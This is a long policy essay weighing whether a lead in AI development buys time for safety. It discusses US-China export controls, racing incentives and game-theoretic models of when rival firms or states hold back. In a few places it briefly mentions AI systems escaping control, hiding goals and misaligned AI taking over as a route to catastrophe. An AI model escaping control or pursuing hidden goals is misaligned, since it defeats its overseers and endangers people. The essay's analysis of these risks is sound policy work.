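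Even a leader that never slowed down might prevent a disaster by developing powerful AI before someone more dangerous does. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei writes in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse. AI could do the work without them. Aschenbrenner fears that a government with superintelligence and a robot army could stay in power permanently, because it would no longer have to worry about coups or uprisings.

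Amodei makes a similar argument about military power, comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's more immediate example is that if a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable system.

Anthropic also thinks that Chinese developers are less careful. None of the 13 it counted had disclosed testing whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards, although Anthropic notes that they now seem to be keeping their best models private.

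A leader that fears a rival will win is reluctant to use its lead for safety work, because every month of delay brings the rival closer. Developing advanced AI first protects people from AI in the wrong hands, but it doesn't protect them from AI that nobody controls, because an American system that escaped control would be as dangerous as a Chinese one.

AI companies could also be the wrong hands. In the essay that Axios quotes, Amodei names them as the next tier of risk because they control large data centres and can influence many millions of users. In the future Anthropic hopes for, a few companies lead the world and all of them are American, so this danger would remain however far China fell behind.

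### Widening the lead without speeding up

Amodei asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes this as a tension that he leaves unresolved. However, the United States could do both by slowing China down more than itself.

Export controls are the main way to do this. American companies design the most capable AI chips, and American rules stop them from selling the best ones to China. The United States and its allies also restrict exports of the machines that make such chips. A developer with fewer chips can train only smaller models and run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Amodei told ChinaTalk that whether China's leading company could keep making models close to the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get.

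Delaying the follower is the way to gain a lead that suffers least from reciprocity. In the earlier example, controls that delay the follower by six months move its date from month 30 to month 36, while the leader's stays at month 24. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as NDTV notes, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out there that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. If retaliation delayed the leader by six months too, the dates would be months 30 and 36. The lead would be back at six months, but the world would have gained half a year to prepare. When both sides speed up instead, the dates are months 18 and 24. Mutual obstruction is expensive and may sour relations, but it doesn't shorten the time left to prepare.

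China can also respond by building its own supply of chips, which would weaken the argument more. This would bring the follower's date forward again, perhaps to before month 30 if the controls provoked a larger effort than China would otherwise have made. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump has been open to selling, to develop its own industry. It also reports that China has kept narrowing the gap in AI despite the restrictions.

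Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, so the controls did not cause the effort. It also thinks the effort is failing, and cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic argues that better algorithms are unlikely to fill the gap, because finding them takes computing power too.

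China is closer behind than one would expect if the controls worked well. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. These gaps in enforcement are a plausible explanation, but they also mean that the forecast lead of 12 to 24 months depends on controls that nobody has yet managed to enforce.

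Aschenbrenner supported the controls but was less confident that a shortage of chips would hold China back. In 2024 he thought China's existing manufacturing technology was good enough for AI, with Huawei's chips offering perhaps a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money. He expected electricity to limit AI development more than chips would, and he thought China had the advantage there because it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Anthropic's figures are two years newer and so far support its view that chip production is a serious obstacle.

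How much a Chinese chip supply matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028, which may be too soon for Chinese factories to catch up. If dangerous AI arrives in 2035, export controls may delay China mainly in years when a lead matters less, and by then China may have a chip industry that the United States can't cut off.

### A lead for power

The US government also wants to stay ahead, but mainly for reasons other than safety. Trump has opposed calls to slow down, and Kumari quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the belief behind such remarks, which is that the first country to build something like AGI wins because it will use the advantage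 for strategic gain.

Aschenbrenner holds this view in addition to his argument about safety. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 soldiers while killing tens of thousands of Iraqis. Anthropic also lists deterrence among the benefits of the good future it describes.

People who want a lead for safety and people who want it for power can support the same policies for a long time. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, called for "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and in other science, technology and manufacturing, which a person could want for either reason. The two groups would disagree when the leader has a chance to slow down. Someone who values the lead for safety should be willing to give up six months of it at the dangerous moment, because the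 lead was meant to make that possible, while someone who values it for power would count those months as a loss.

Pursuing a lead for the sake of power can also make the lead less useful for safety. If a follower comes to believe that the leader would use victory to dominate it, the follower has more reason to fear losing. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, if this raises the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 1, a lead of 0.2 allows half the safety level it did before. The leader would have to double its lead to be as careful as before.

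## The case that the argument defeats itself when everyone acts on it

Suppose every developer accepts the case for a lead and tries to get further ahead for the sake of safety. According to one objection, they will end up no further apart and in more danger than before:

1. Each rival believes that AI will be safer if it is ahead, because it trusts itself to take more care than the others.
2. Each therefore speeds up.
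3. Because they all speed up, the gap between them stays about the same.
4. They all reach dangerous capability sooner, and have done less safety work by then.
5. The risk is therefore higher than if none of them had tried to get ahead.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but gives his own views, uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down for safety without falling behind. He points out that a developer can burn only as much time as it is ahead, which may not be much if everyone is racing, even if they all want a lead so that they can slow down later.

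The five steps show that the rivals do worse as a group. A single developer might still gain by speeding up, just as each player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and separately Katzke and Futerman, go further and argue that racing is bad for the racers themselves, including the winner.

### Less time at every level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against people who want a nation to race for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of the world. They initially grant their opponents' assumptions that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give this advantage to whoever alone controlled it, that national security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. A developer that wants a lead for safety may not want to dominate anyone, but it speeds up too, so what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about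 safety research also applies to it.

This case draws on a simple picture from Carlsmith's essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Capability research moves the frontier and safety research extends the range, and the developer is safe while the frontier stays inside the range. To keep it there, the developer must know roughly where both are and be able to stop if the frontier gets too close to the limit of its safety range.

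Much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop, and racing makes stopping harder. Researchers test models for dangerous capabilities, forecast progress and audit models for hidden goals. They may find that the next model is dangerous, but a developer that can't delay can do little about it. A developer with a comfortable lead could act on the warning, but speeding up gives a developer no more time to act if its rivals keep pace.

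Racing also leaves less time for the research itself, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example of a race that doubles the speed of development. Let tₖ be the number of months the frontier spends at level k, and rₖ the safety progress that researchers make per month with AI of that level. Their total progress before level n is

r₀t₀ + r₁t₁ + … + rₙ₋₁tₙ₋₁

If racing halves the time spent at each stage of AI development, it halves the total amount of safety research, however fast that research goes at each stage. So racing does harm even if better AI makes safety research much faster, which is the usual reason for thinking that slowing down early achieves little.

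In a hypothetical case, the capability frontier starts at level 0, the safety range initially extends to level 2, and level 10 is the dangerous level. Safety research adds one level to the range every nine months. Each new level of capability takes 12 months normally and six months in a race. The leader is six months ahead.

| | Leader reaches level 10 | Safety range by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody races | month 120 | 15.3 |
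| Both race | month 60 | 8.7 |
| Both race, and the leader waits six months | month 66 | 9.3 |
| Both race, and the leader waits 12 months | month 72 | 10.0 |

The leader would have to wait 12 months to be safe, but its lead runs out after six. Racing has left it with 60 fewer months of safety research, and using up its lead recovers only six of them. A 12-month lead would have been enough, so the objection is strongest when leads are short.

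Aschenbrenner and Amodei could reply that r is much higher at the late levels. If so, the best plan is to move quickly through the early levels and spend a long time at the late ones, which is roughly what they propose. But the leader can stay at a late level only as long as its lead lasts, unless its rivals slow down too. If racing leaves the lead unchanged, it reduces the time spent at the early levels without adding time at the late ones.

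More time for alignment research would also address only part of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad: misaligned AI could take over, people could misuse AI that does what they want, a nation could start a war to keep its rival from getting AGI, repeated disruptions could add up to a collapse, and competition could push people to gradually hand over power to AI. Alignment removes only the first of these risks. The others call for laws, agreements and working institutions, which the secrecy of a race makes harder to build.

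### When holding back becomes the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's decision tables begin with a prisoner's dilemma. After the two changes already described, racing still does at least as well as holding back whatever the rival does. In their last table they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risk of catastrophe and perhaps of war:

| Final table | B holds back | B races |
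|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, and A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too.

The result depends on raising the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which is hard to justify. Mutual restraint is worth that much partly because the two sides have agreements and ways to check and enforce them, but they would first have to create these. A simpler way to reach the same result is to deduct for the danger of racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a mutual race because racing is dangerous, but they don't lower the payoff of racing alone, although a nation that races alone could also lose control of its AI. Even without the increase, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, so any deduction for racing alone produces a stag hunt, as long as racing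 alone is still worth more than the 1 point for a mutual race.

### Why the prize makes the race dangerous

Katzke and Futerman think an advocate of an American race to superintelligence must believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either belief, but argue that anyone who holds both should want to avoid the race.

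If both beliefs are true, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of attack, but each has a problem. If China didn't understand what superintelligence means, there would be no rival to beat. The United States might keep its progress secret, but it could hardly hide the enormous data centres it would need. China might also hold back because it thought it could still win, but then the race would have to be close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

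This is a serious problem for the claim that a lead makes AI development safer. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a short lead gives the leader no time for safety work, and a long one gives the follower a reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their paper, warns that an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

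The conditions that would produce a decisive military advantage also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. Control is also hardest during a leap, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a far stronger one, and researchers have little time to find new ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a leap will happen. They suggest that a state with AI at level 30 might overpower a rival with AI at level 15 even if no single step between those levels is decisive. In that case control may be easier, but a small lead is also worth less.

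Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as much power over Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman think this could destroy the democracy that advocates of the race want to protect.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works only against people who hold both beliefs. Aschenbrenner seems to, and he expects rivals to consider attacking data centres. But a company may want a lead over its competitor simply so that it can test its models for longer. It doesn't have to believe in a decisive military advantage, and its competitor isn't going to attack its data centres. Most of the paper therefore doesn't apply to this company, though the point about lost research time does.

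### "Someone other than Google"

The objection assumes that every rival thinks of itself as the careful one, and OpenAI's early history partly supports this. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email to Elon Musk from Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he proposed requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

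However, OpenAI's founders seem to have worried more about Google's power than its carelessness. Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In an email that Tech Emails published, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that he and others shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, could create "an AGI dictatorship". So the first step of the objection should be a little broader, and say that each rival may think it would be the better winner because it is more careful or because it would use the power better. Either belief gives it a reason to speed up.

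OpenAI and DeepMind also competed for the same people from the start. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and the next day OpenAI added $100,000 to the founding team's salaries of $175,000. Two months later Musk wanted to offer new recruits even more, because he thought OpenAI would otherwise "get whipped by Deepmind". The bidding shows how quickly a lab with high-minded aims can be drawn into a contest with a lab it distrusts, though it doesn't prove that either lab made faster progress.

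Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *The Checklist*, an Anthropic researcher writes that the company's ability to do safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". That gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the frontier even if OpenAI is just as careful. Amodei rejects racing to beat a careless company. Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI that each rival thinks it would be the better winner. But its case suggests that the objection can hold without that premise, because if every lab needs frontier models for its safety work, each has to keep up with the others.

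Musk later competed with OpenAI too. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes a post in which OpenAI's founders complain that he told them they would fail, "started a competitor" and then sued them. So people who distrusted or fell out with the leading lab have repeatedly started another one. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, extra teams can make a race more dangerous.

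### If the rival would race anyway

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence often say that China would race regardless of what the United States did. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds this claim more common than the argument that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that its report gave no evidence for its claims about China's intentions. Mateusz thinks such a program could start the race it was meant to respond to.

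Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race no matter what, and that a nation that races makes its rival more likely to race too. They take no position on whether a nation should race if its rival were certain to. In 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had started, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and many leading models had open weights. The last of these reasons has since weakened, because Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models private.

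The case for rushing depends on how sure a developer is that its rival will rush. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if developer A rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if developer B does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A therefore lowers the risk by beating a rival that is certain to rush, but raises it by 40 percentage points if the rival would have held back.

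Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that B rushes even if A holds back. Suppose also that B always rushes if A does, and that A then wins with probability f. Holding back carries a risk of 10 + 50p percent and rushing a risk of 60 − 10f percent, so rushing lowers the risk only if

p > 1 − f/5

To justify rushing, A has to think B is more than 80 percent likely to rush anyway if A is sure to win, and more than 90 percent likely if A has an even chance of winning. These thresholds are based only on the risk of extinction, and a country that cares a lot about who wins would rush on weaker evidence.

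A large difference in care can justify rushing. If A's risk were 20 percent instead of 50, one threshold would fall from 80 percent to 20 and the other from 90 percent to 60. But B can make the same argument. If each side puts its own risk at 50 percent and the other's at 60, and each is sure that the other will rush, both rush. Whichever is right, they accept a risk of at least 50 percent when they could have had one of 10 percent.

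The example also assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, but Carlsmith notes that a second project may add its own risk. If both sides build superintelligence and the two could fail independently, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80 percent. A would then make things worse by rushing, even if its rival was certain to rush.

People also say, often almost correctly, that one developer's restraint would change nothing. Carlsmith accepts that when one developer drops out, the others remain as dangerous as before, though the one that left could still do safety research that benefits everyone. This is only a reason not to stop alone, and it doesn't show that speeding up would help or that the rivals shouldn't all slow down together. He thinks a government is more likely to coordinate a slowdown among companies in its own country than several governments are to coordinate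 one among themselves, but he is fairly pessimistic about both.

Of these replies, only the claim that the rival is already going as fast as it can would refute a step in the objection. If the rival is, the leader widens the gap by speeding up, and the third step is false. But a rival that is trying as hard as it can will still go faster if the leader gives it more to copy. The reply therefore works only if the rival's speed is limited by something the leader's progress doesn't affect, such as a shortage of chips, and the leader stops its models and methods from leaking.

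Even then, as in the earlier example of a follower that doesn't respond, racing doesn't give the leader more time. It only lets the leader have more capable AI while it waits. So the objection doesn't defeat the reply if the follower would reach dangerous AI at the same time whatever the leader did, and if the leader really is more careful or uses the wait well.

The United States comes closest to meeting these conditions against China, if export controls do limit China's speed. But ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about twice as far behind if it couldn't learn from American work, which suggests that its speed still depends heavily on how fast the United States goes. The conditions are much harder to meet among American companies, which can buy the same chips and hire each other's researchers.

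## The case that rivals can hold back out of self-interest

The five-step objection assumes that rivals will speed up when a competitor does. They could also hold back when a competitor does, since a disaster would ruin all of them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* quotes both men and includes Amodei's warning that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

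Two models from 2026 show when restraint benefits even players who care only about themselves and can't bind each other to an agreement. One model covers companies that want profit, and the other covers states that want supremacy.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and each firm immediately sees what the other does. Capability can be counted in years of racing, so a year of racing adds 1 and a year at half speed adds 0.5.

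The safety threshold is the capability level that people can handle safely with present knowledge and institutions. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do, so a firm that keeps racing will eventually pass it. The frontier is the capability level of the more capable firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is the chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and it may grow with the distance above the threshold. If the firms pause there, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up, because the risky system still exists.

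Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

A year of racing raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance. The firms care only about profit, and they discount future profits at a rate r. A disaster that killed millions of people would therefore count only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider harm would hold back more readily.

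The comparison is between two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm goes at full speed in every situation. A pacing firm adjusts its speed to its position relative to its rival and the threshold. If it is behind its rival, it races until it catches up, because its progress adds nothing to the risk until it reaches the frontier. If two pacing firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance with it at its speed, g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them.

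A leader using the pacing strategy knows that the follower is coming. It races to a chosen distance above the threshold and pauses there. If the threshold reaches that point before the follower does, the leader moves with the threshold until the follower catches up. If the follower gets there first, both wait for the threshold.

A leader already above the threshold may still race further before it pauses, because once it pauses, its capability stops growing and the follower starts to close the gap. If the hazard rises gradually with distance above the threshold, a short extra run delays both losses and adds only a little risk. The leader stops at the distance where the extra risk outweighs the gain. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the leader has no reason to stop partway, so it either pauses at once or races forever.

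### Better for both, but not yet an equilibrium

Take two firms that are level and exactly at the threshold. Let α = 0.20, β = 0.10, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, and let the hazard be a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until a disaster ends them. If both pace, their profits grow by 5 percent a year and there is no disaster. In years of current profit, these futures are worth

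both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ)

both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 10

Pacing and racing are worth the same to each firm when the hazard λ equals (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5 percent a year. At a hazard of 8 percent a year, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, and racing is worth 7.7 years.

Below 5 percent, permanent pacing from this position cannot be an equilibrium. A firm that breaks away sets the frontier itself, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much. It would therefore never keep pacing if that earned it less than a joint race.

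Pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is above 5 percent, but racing is also an equilibrium until the hazard reaches (1 − g)α, or 10 percent. When both firms slow down, each loses 10 points of profit growth from its own slowdown and regains 5 from its rival's. A firm that slows down alone loses the full 10. At a hazard of 8 percent, a firm would therefore slow down with its rival but not alone.

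| Hazard above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle range the firms are in a stag hunt, and we can calculate how much trust they need to hold back. Suppose one firm is at the threshold with a lead of half a year, and the hazard is 8 percent. If it races at once, its future is worth 7.7 years of current profit. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the follower catches up after a year. Valued from the start, the leader's future is then worth 9.5 years of profit if both firms pace, and 7.5 if the follower keeps racing and the leader starts racing again. Because the leader loses so little by trying, it should slow down if it thinks the follower is more than about 7 percent likely to join it. At a hazard of 6 percent, that chance has to be above 43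 percent.

In the newer model, the leader loses little by trying to hold back, because it can start racing again immediately. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by the same economists, treats stopping as permanent because a firm may be unable to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. A short pause that keeps the staff in place is closer to the newer model, but a long pause may be closer to the older one.

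The cut-offs depend on how fast safety improves. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, they fall to 2.5 and 5 percent, because keeping pace with safety now means giving up less growth. Faster safety work can therefore make restraint profitable as well as directly reducing the danger.

They also depend on how fast profits grow. A hazard of 5 percent a year is already large, adding up to a 39 percent chance of disaster over ten years. But if joint racing raised profits by 40 percent a year instead of 10, the firms would prefer pacing only once the hazard reached 20 percent a year. This is the least reassuring feature of the model, because the firms whose profits are growing fastest are the most tempted to race.

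Firms that cooperate may still accept some danger, because self-interest leads them to the most profitable arrangement they can sustain, which may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range, if r + λ is less than α, two firms at the threshold can both do better than pacing by taking turns. One races while the other waits, and each threatens to race forever if the other breaks the pattern. As they take turns, the frontier moves above the threshold.

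### A leader that lets its rival catch up

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and neither firm then gains by pulling ahead. The firms end up equally advanced and safe, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model rivals are most dangerous when they are equally advanced.

A lead is still valuable because the leader sets the frontier, so only the leader can lower the risk on its own. A firm level with a rival that never slows down can't reduce the risk at all. With g = 0.5, a leader at the threshold can use a six-month lead to pace for a year, because the follower gains only half a year of racing on it each year.

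However, a larger lead can also make the leader less willing to slow down. The leader benefits from pacing only once the rival has caught up and paces too, so a larger lead means a longer wait. With a hazard of 6 percent, a leader at the threshold does better to race forever if it is more than about 13 months ahead. At 8 percent the limit is almost four years, and above 10 percent there is no limit. These numbers are only illustrative, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that in the pacing equilibrium, a leader that races at one gap would also race at any larger gap. Where the danger is serious but moderate, this counts against the claim that a lead makes development safer.

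The firms also have to start holding back early. If they are level but already above the threshold, they face the hazard for as long as they wait for safety to catch up. They will wait up to about 27 months at a hazard of 8 percent, but only about 11 at 6 percent. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they race forever, even in the pacing equilibrium. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to do most of the slowing down late in development. In this model, that works only if the frontier hasn't already moved too far beyond what people can handle.

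The assumption most open to question is that safety improves at a fixed rate, g, whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need frontier models for their work, as Anthropic says its own do, then safety may improve more slowly during a pause and the firms would have to wait longer. But a firm that paused could also move its staff to safety research and shorten the wait.

### Racing in secret

So far each firm has known the other's speed, but Fudenberg and Koh also consider a deployment lag, the time between when a developer has a capability internally and when outsiders can see it. Each firm then watches its rival's released models and races forever if it sees signs of cheating.

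A firm that cheats can race for the length of the lag, L, before its rival finds out. It then has a lead of L(1 − g), which the rival can't close because both firms now move at full speed. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain.

In the example, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−λL))/λ + e^(−λL)/(0.05 + λ)

where the first term is the profit before discovery and the second the profit after it, both counted from the date when the cheat's first secret model comes out. Pacing is still worth 10. With a hazard of 6 percent, cheating is worth 9.5 if the lag is one year and 10.3 if it is three, so the temptation wins somewhere in between. The table gives the longest lag at which the firms can keep pacing.

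| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

By these figures, a lag of a few months would break the arrangement only if the hazard was barely above 5 percent. But the model probably makes secrecy look less harmful than it is. In the model, internal systems bring no profit and cause no disaster until the firm releases them. A real developer can use an unreleased system to speed up its research, which makes cheating more rewarding, and a system that escaped before its release could cause a disaster that nobody outside the firm saw coming.

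Racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so openness can make pacing possible but can't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm might commit to revealing its internal progress, for instance by letting in evaluators from METR, which tests AI models and assesses their risks. A firm that wants its rival to pace would have a selfish reason to let the evaluators in.

### A moratorium between two states

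Roussel and colleagues ask whether two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Four quantities determine what is best for it:

- Δ, the capability gap between the front-runner and the follower;
- σ, the technological uncertainty, which determines how often the state that is behind wins anyway;
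- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1;
- C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence.

A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a winner that paused has none. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers, where between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

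If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gains an extra 0.15 of capability, so a gap of 0.1 is two-thirds of that gain.

Take Δ = 0.1, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 4. Losing safely is then worth 0, and a disaster is four times as far below that as winning is above it. The front-runner has a 73 percent chance of winning if both do the same. The payoffs, with the front-runner's first, are:

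| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| **Front-runner pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.00, 0.16 |
| **Front-runner races** | 0.23, −0.48 | 0.02, −0.37 |

This is a stag hunt again, but the two states need very different amounts of trust. The front-runner should pause if it sees more than a 3 percent chance that the follower will pause. The follower needs to see about a 49 percent chance that the front-runner will pause, because if the follower pauses alone, it gives up most of its chance of winning and is still exposed to almost all of the danger.

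The thresholds for other values of C come from two formulas. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states do the same, and let B be 0.15/σ. A state prefers to pause if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/0.15 − 1, when the rival pauses

C ≥ 0.85W(e^B − 1)q/0.15 − 1, when the rival races

The thresholds are 0.39 and 4.31 for the front-runner, whose rival has a 27 percent chance of winning, and 2.79 and 13.4 for the follower. The follower has to fear disaster more before it will pause, because it has more to gain from racing. If the other side pauses, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent, but the front-runner's only from 73 to 92 percent.

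Repeating the calculation for different gaps shows what a lead does:

| Gap | Both race | Both race or both pause | Front-runner pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

A lead helps if the states don't trust each other. At C = 5, level states might both race, but a front-runner with a gap of 0.1 pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too. If the states do trust each other, a lead can raise the risk of disaster. At C = 2, level states could agree to pause and neither would want to break the agreement, but with a gap of 0.2, the follower would break it. The front-runner pauses anyway because it is still slightly more likely to win. The chance of disaster is then about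 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both states race and zero if both pause.

Followers like this one may need something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact resembles the nuclear bargain that Aschenbrenner cites, and it needs no outside enforcement. But if technological supremacy is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only when the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

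A smaller prize also helps. If W falls to 0.7 and the gap is 0.1, a mutual pause becomes possible at C = 1.65 and certain at 2.71, compared with 2.79 and 4.31 when W is 1. Doubling σ to 0.2 while keeping W at 1 lowers these thresholds more, to 1.19 and 1.39. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ works more like the luck in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model.

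For the same reason, states would probably find a real moratorium less attractive than the model implies. In the model, if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe. Waiting has no downside, and the pause always lasts long enough for researchers to solve the safety problem. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for both sides and might end before anybody knew how to build superintelligence safely.

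### How bad losing is compared with disaster

In both models, rivals hold back because a disaster is much worse than losing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that is a year behind earns about 18 percent less than it would if level with the leader, but it loses everything in a disaster. In the states' model with W = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the follower won't join a pause unless the drop from a safe loss to disaster is nearly three times the drop from a safe win to a safe loss.

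Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which is the same as setting C to 0 when W is 1. With those values, the states in Roussel and colleagues' model would race at every gap in the table. So the two papers reach different conclusions about restraint partly because they use different rankings of the outcomes. To choose between them, a reader has to decide which ranking real players have.

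Companies probably fit the gentler assumption, since one that falls behind often keeps earning money, but states may not. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States considers subjection to China as bad as extinction, so W = 1 and C = 0. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage would not think its situation fits a formula in which falling a year behind means an 18 percent loss.

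In both models, a disaster harms every player, so each wants the other to be careful. But each also suffers from the other's carelessness, and this gets worse with more players. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Restraint between two firms or states may therefore be weak evidence that an industry with five serious competitors would hold back.

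According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the same model suggests that a firm that convincingly commits to going more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Making a convincing commitment is difficult because each competitor would like the others to slow down first.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may also delay releasing AI so that its rivals discover the dangers first, which requires another firm to release before it does. In the same model, a race to release early becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

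### Rivals who don't believe in the disaster

The players in both main models know how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Real companies and governments disagree about this, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and only those who believe the danger is real have a self-interested reason to hold back.

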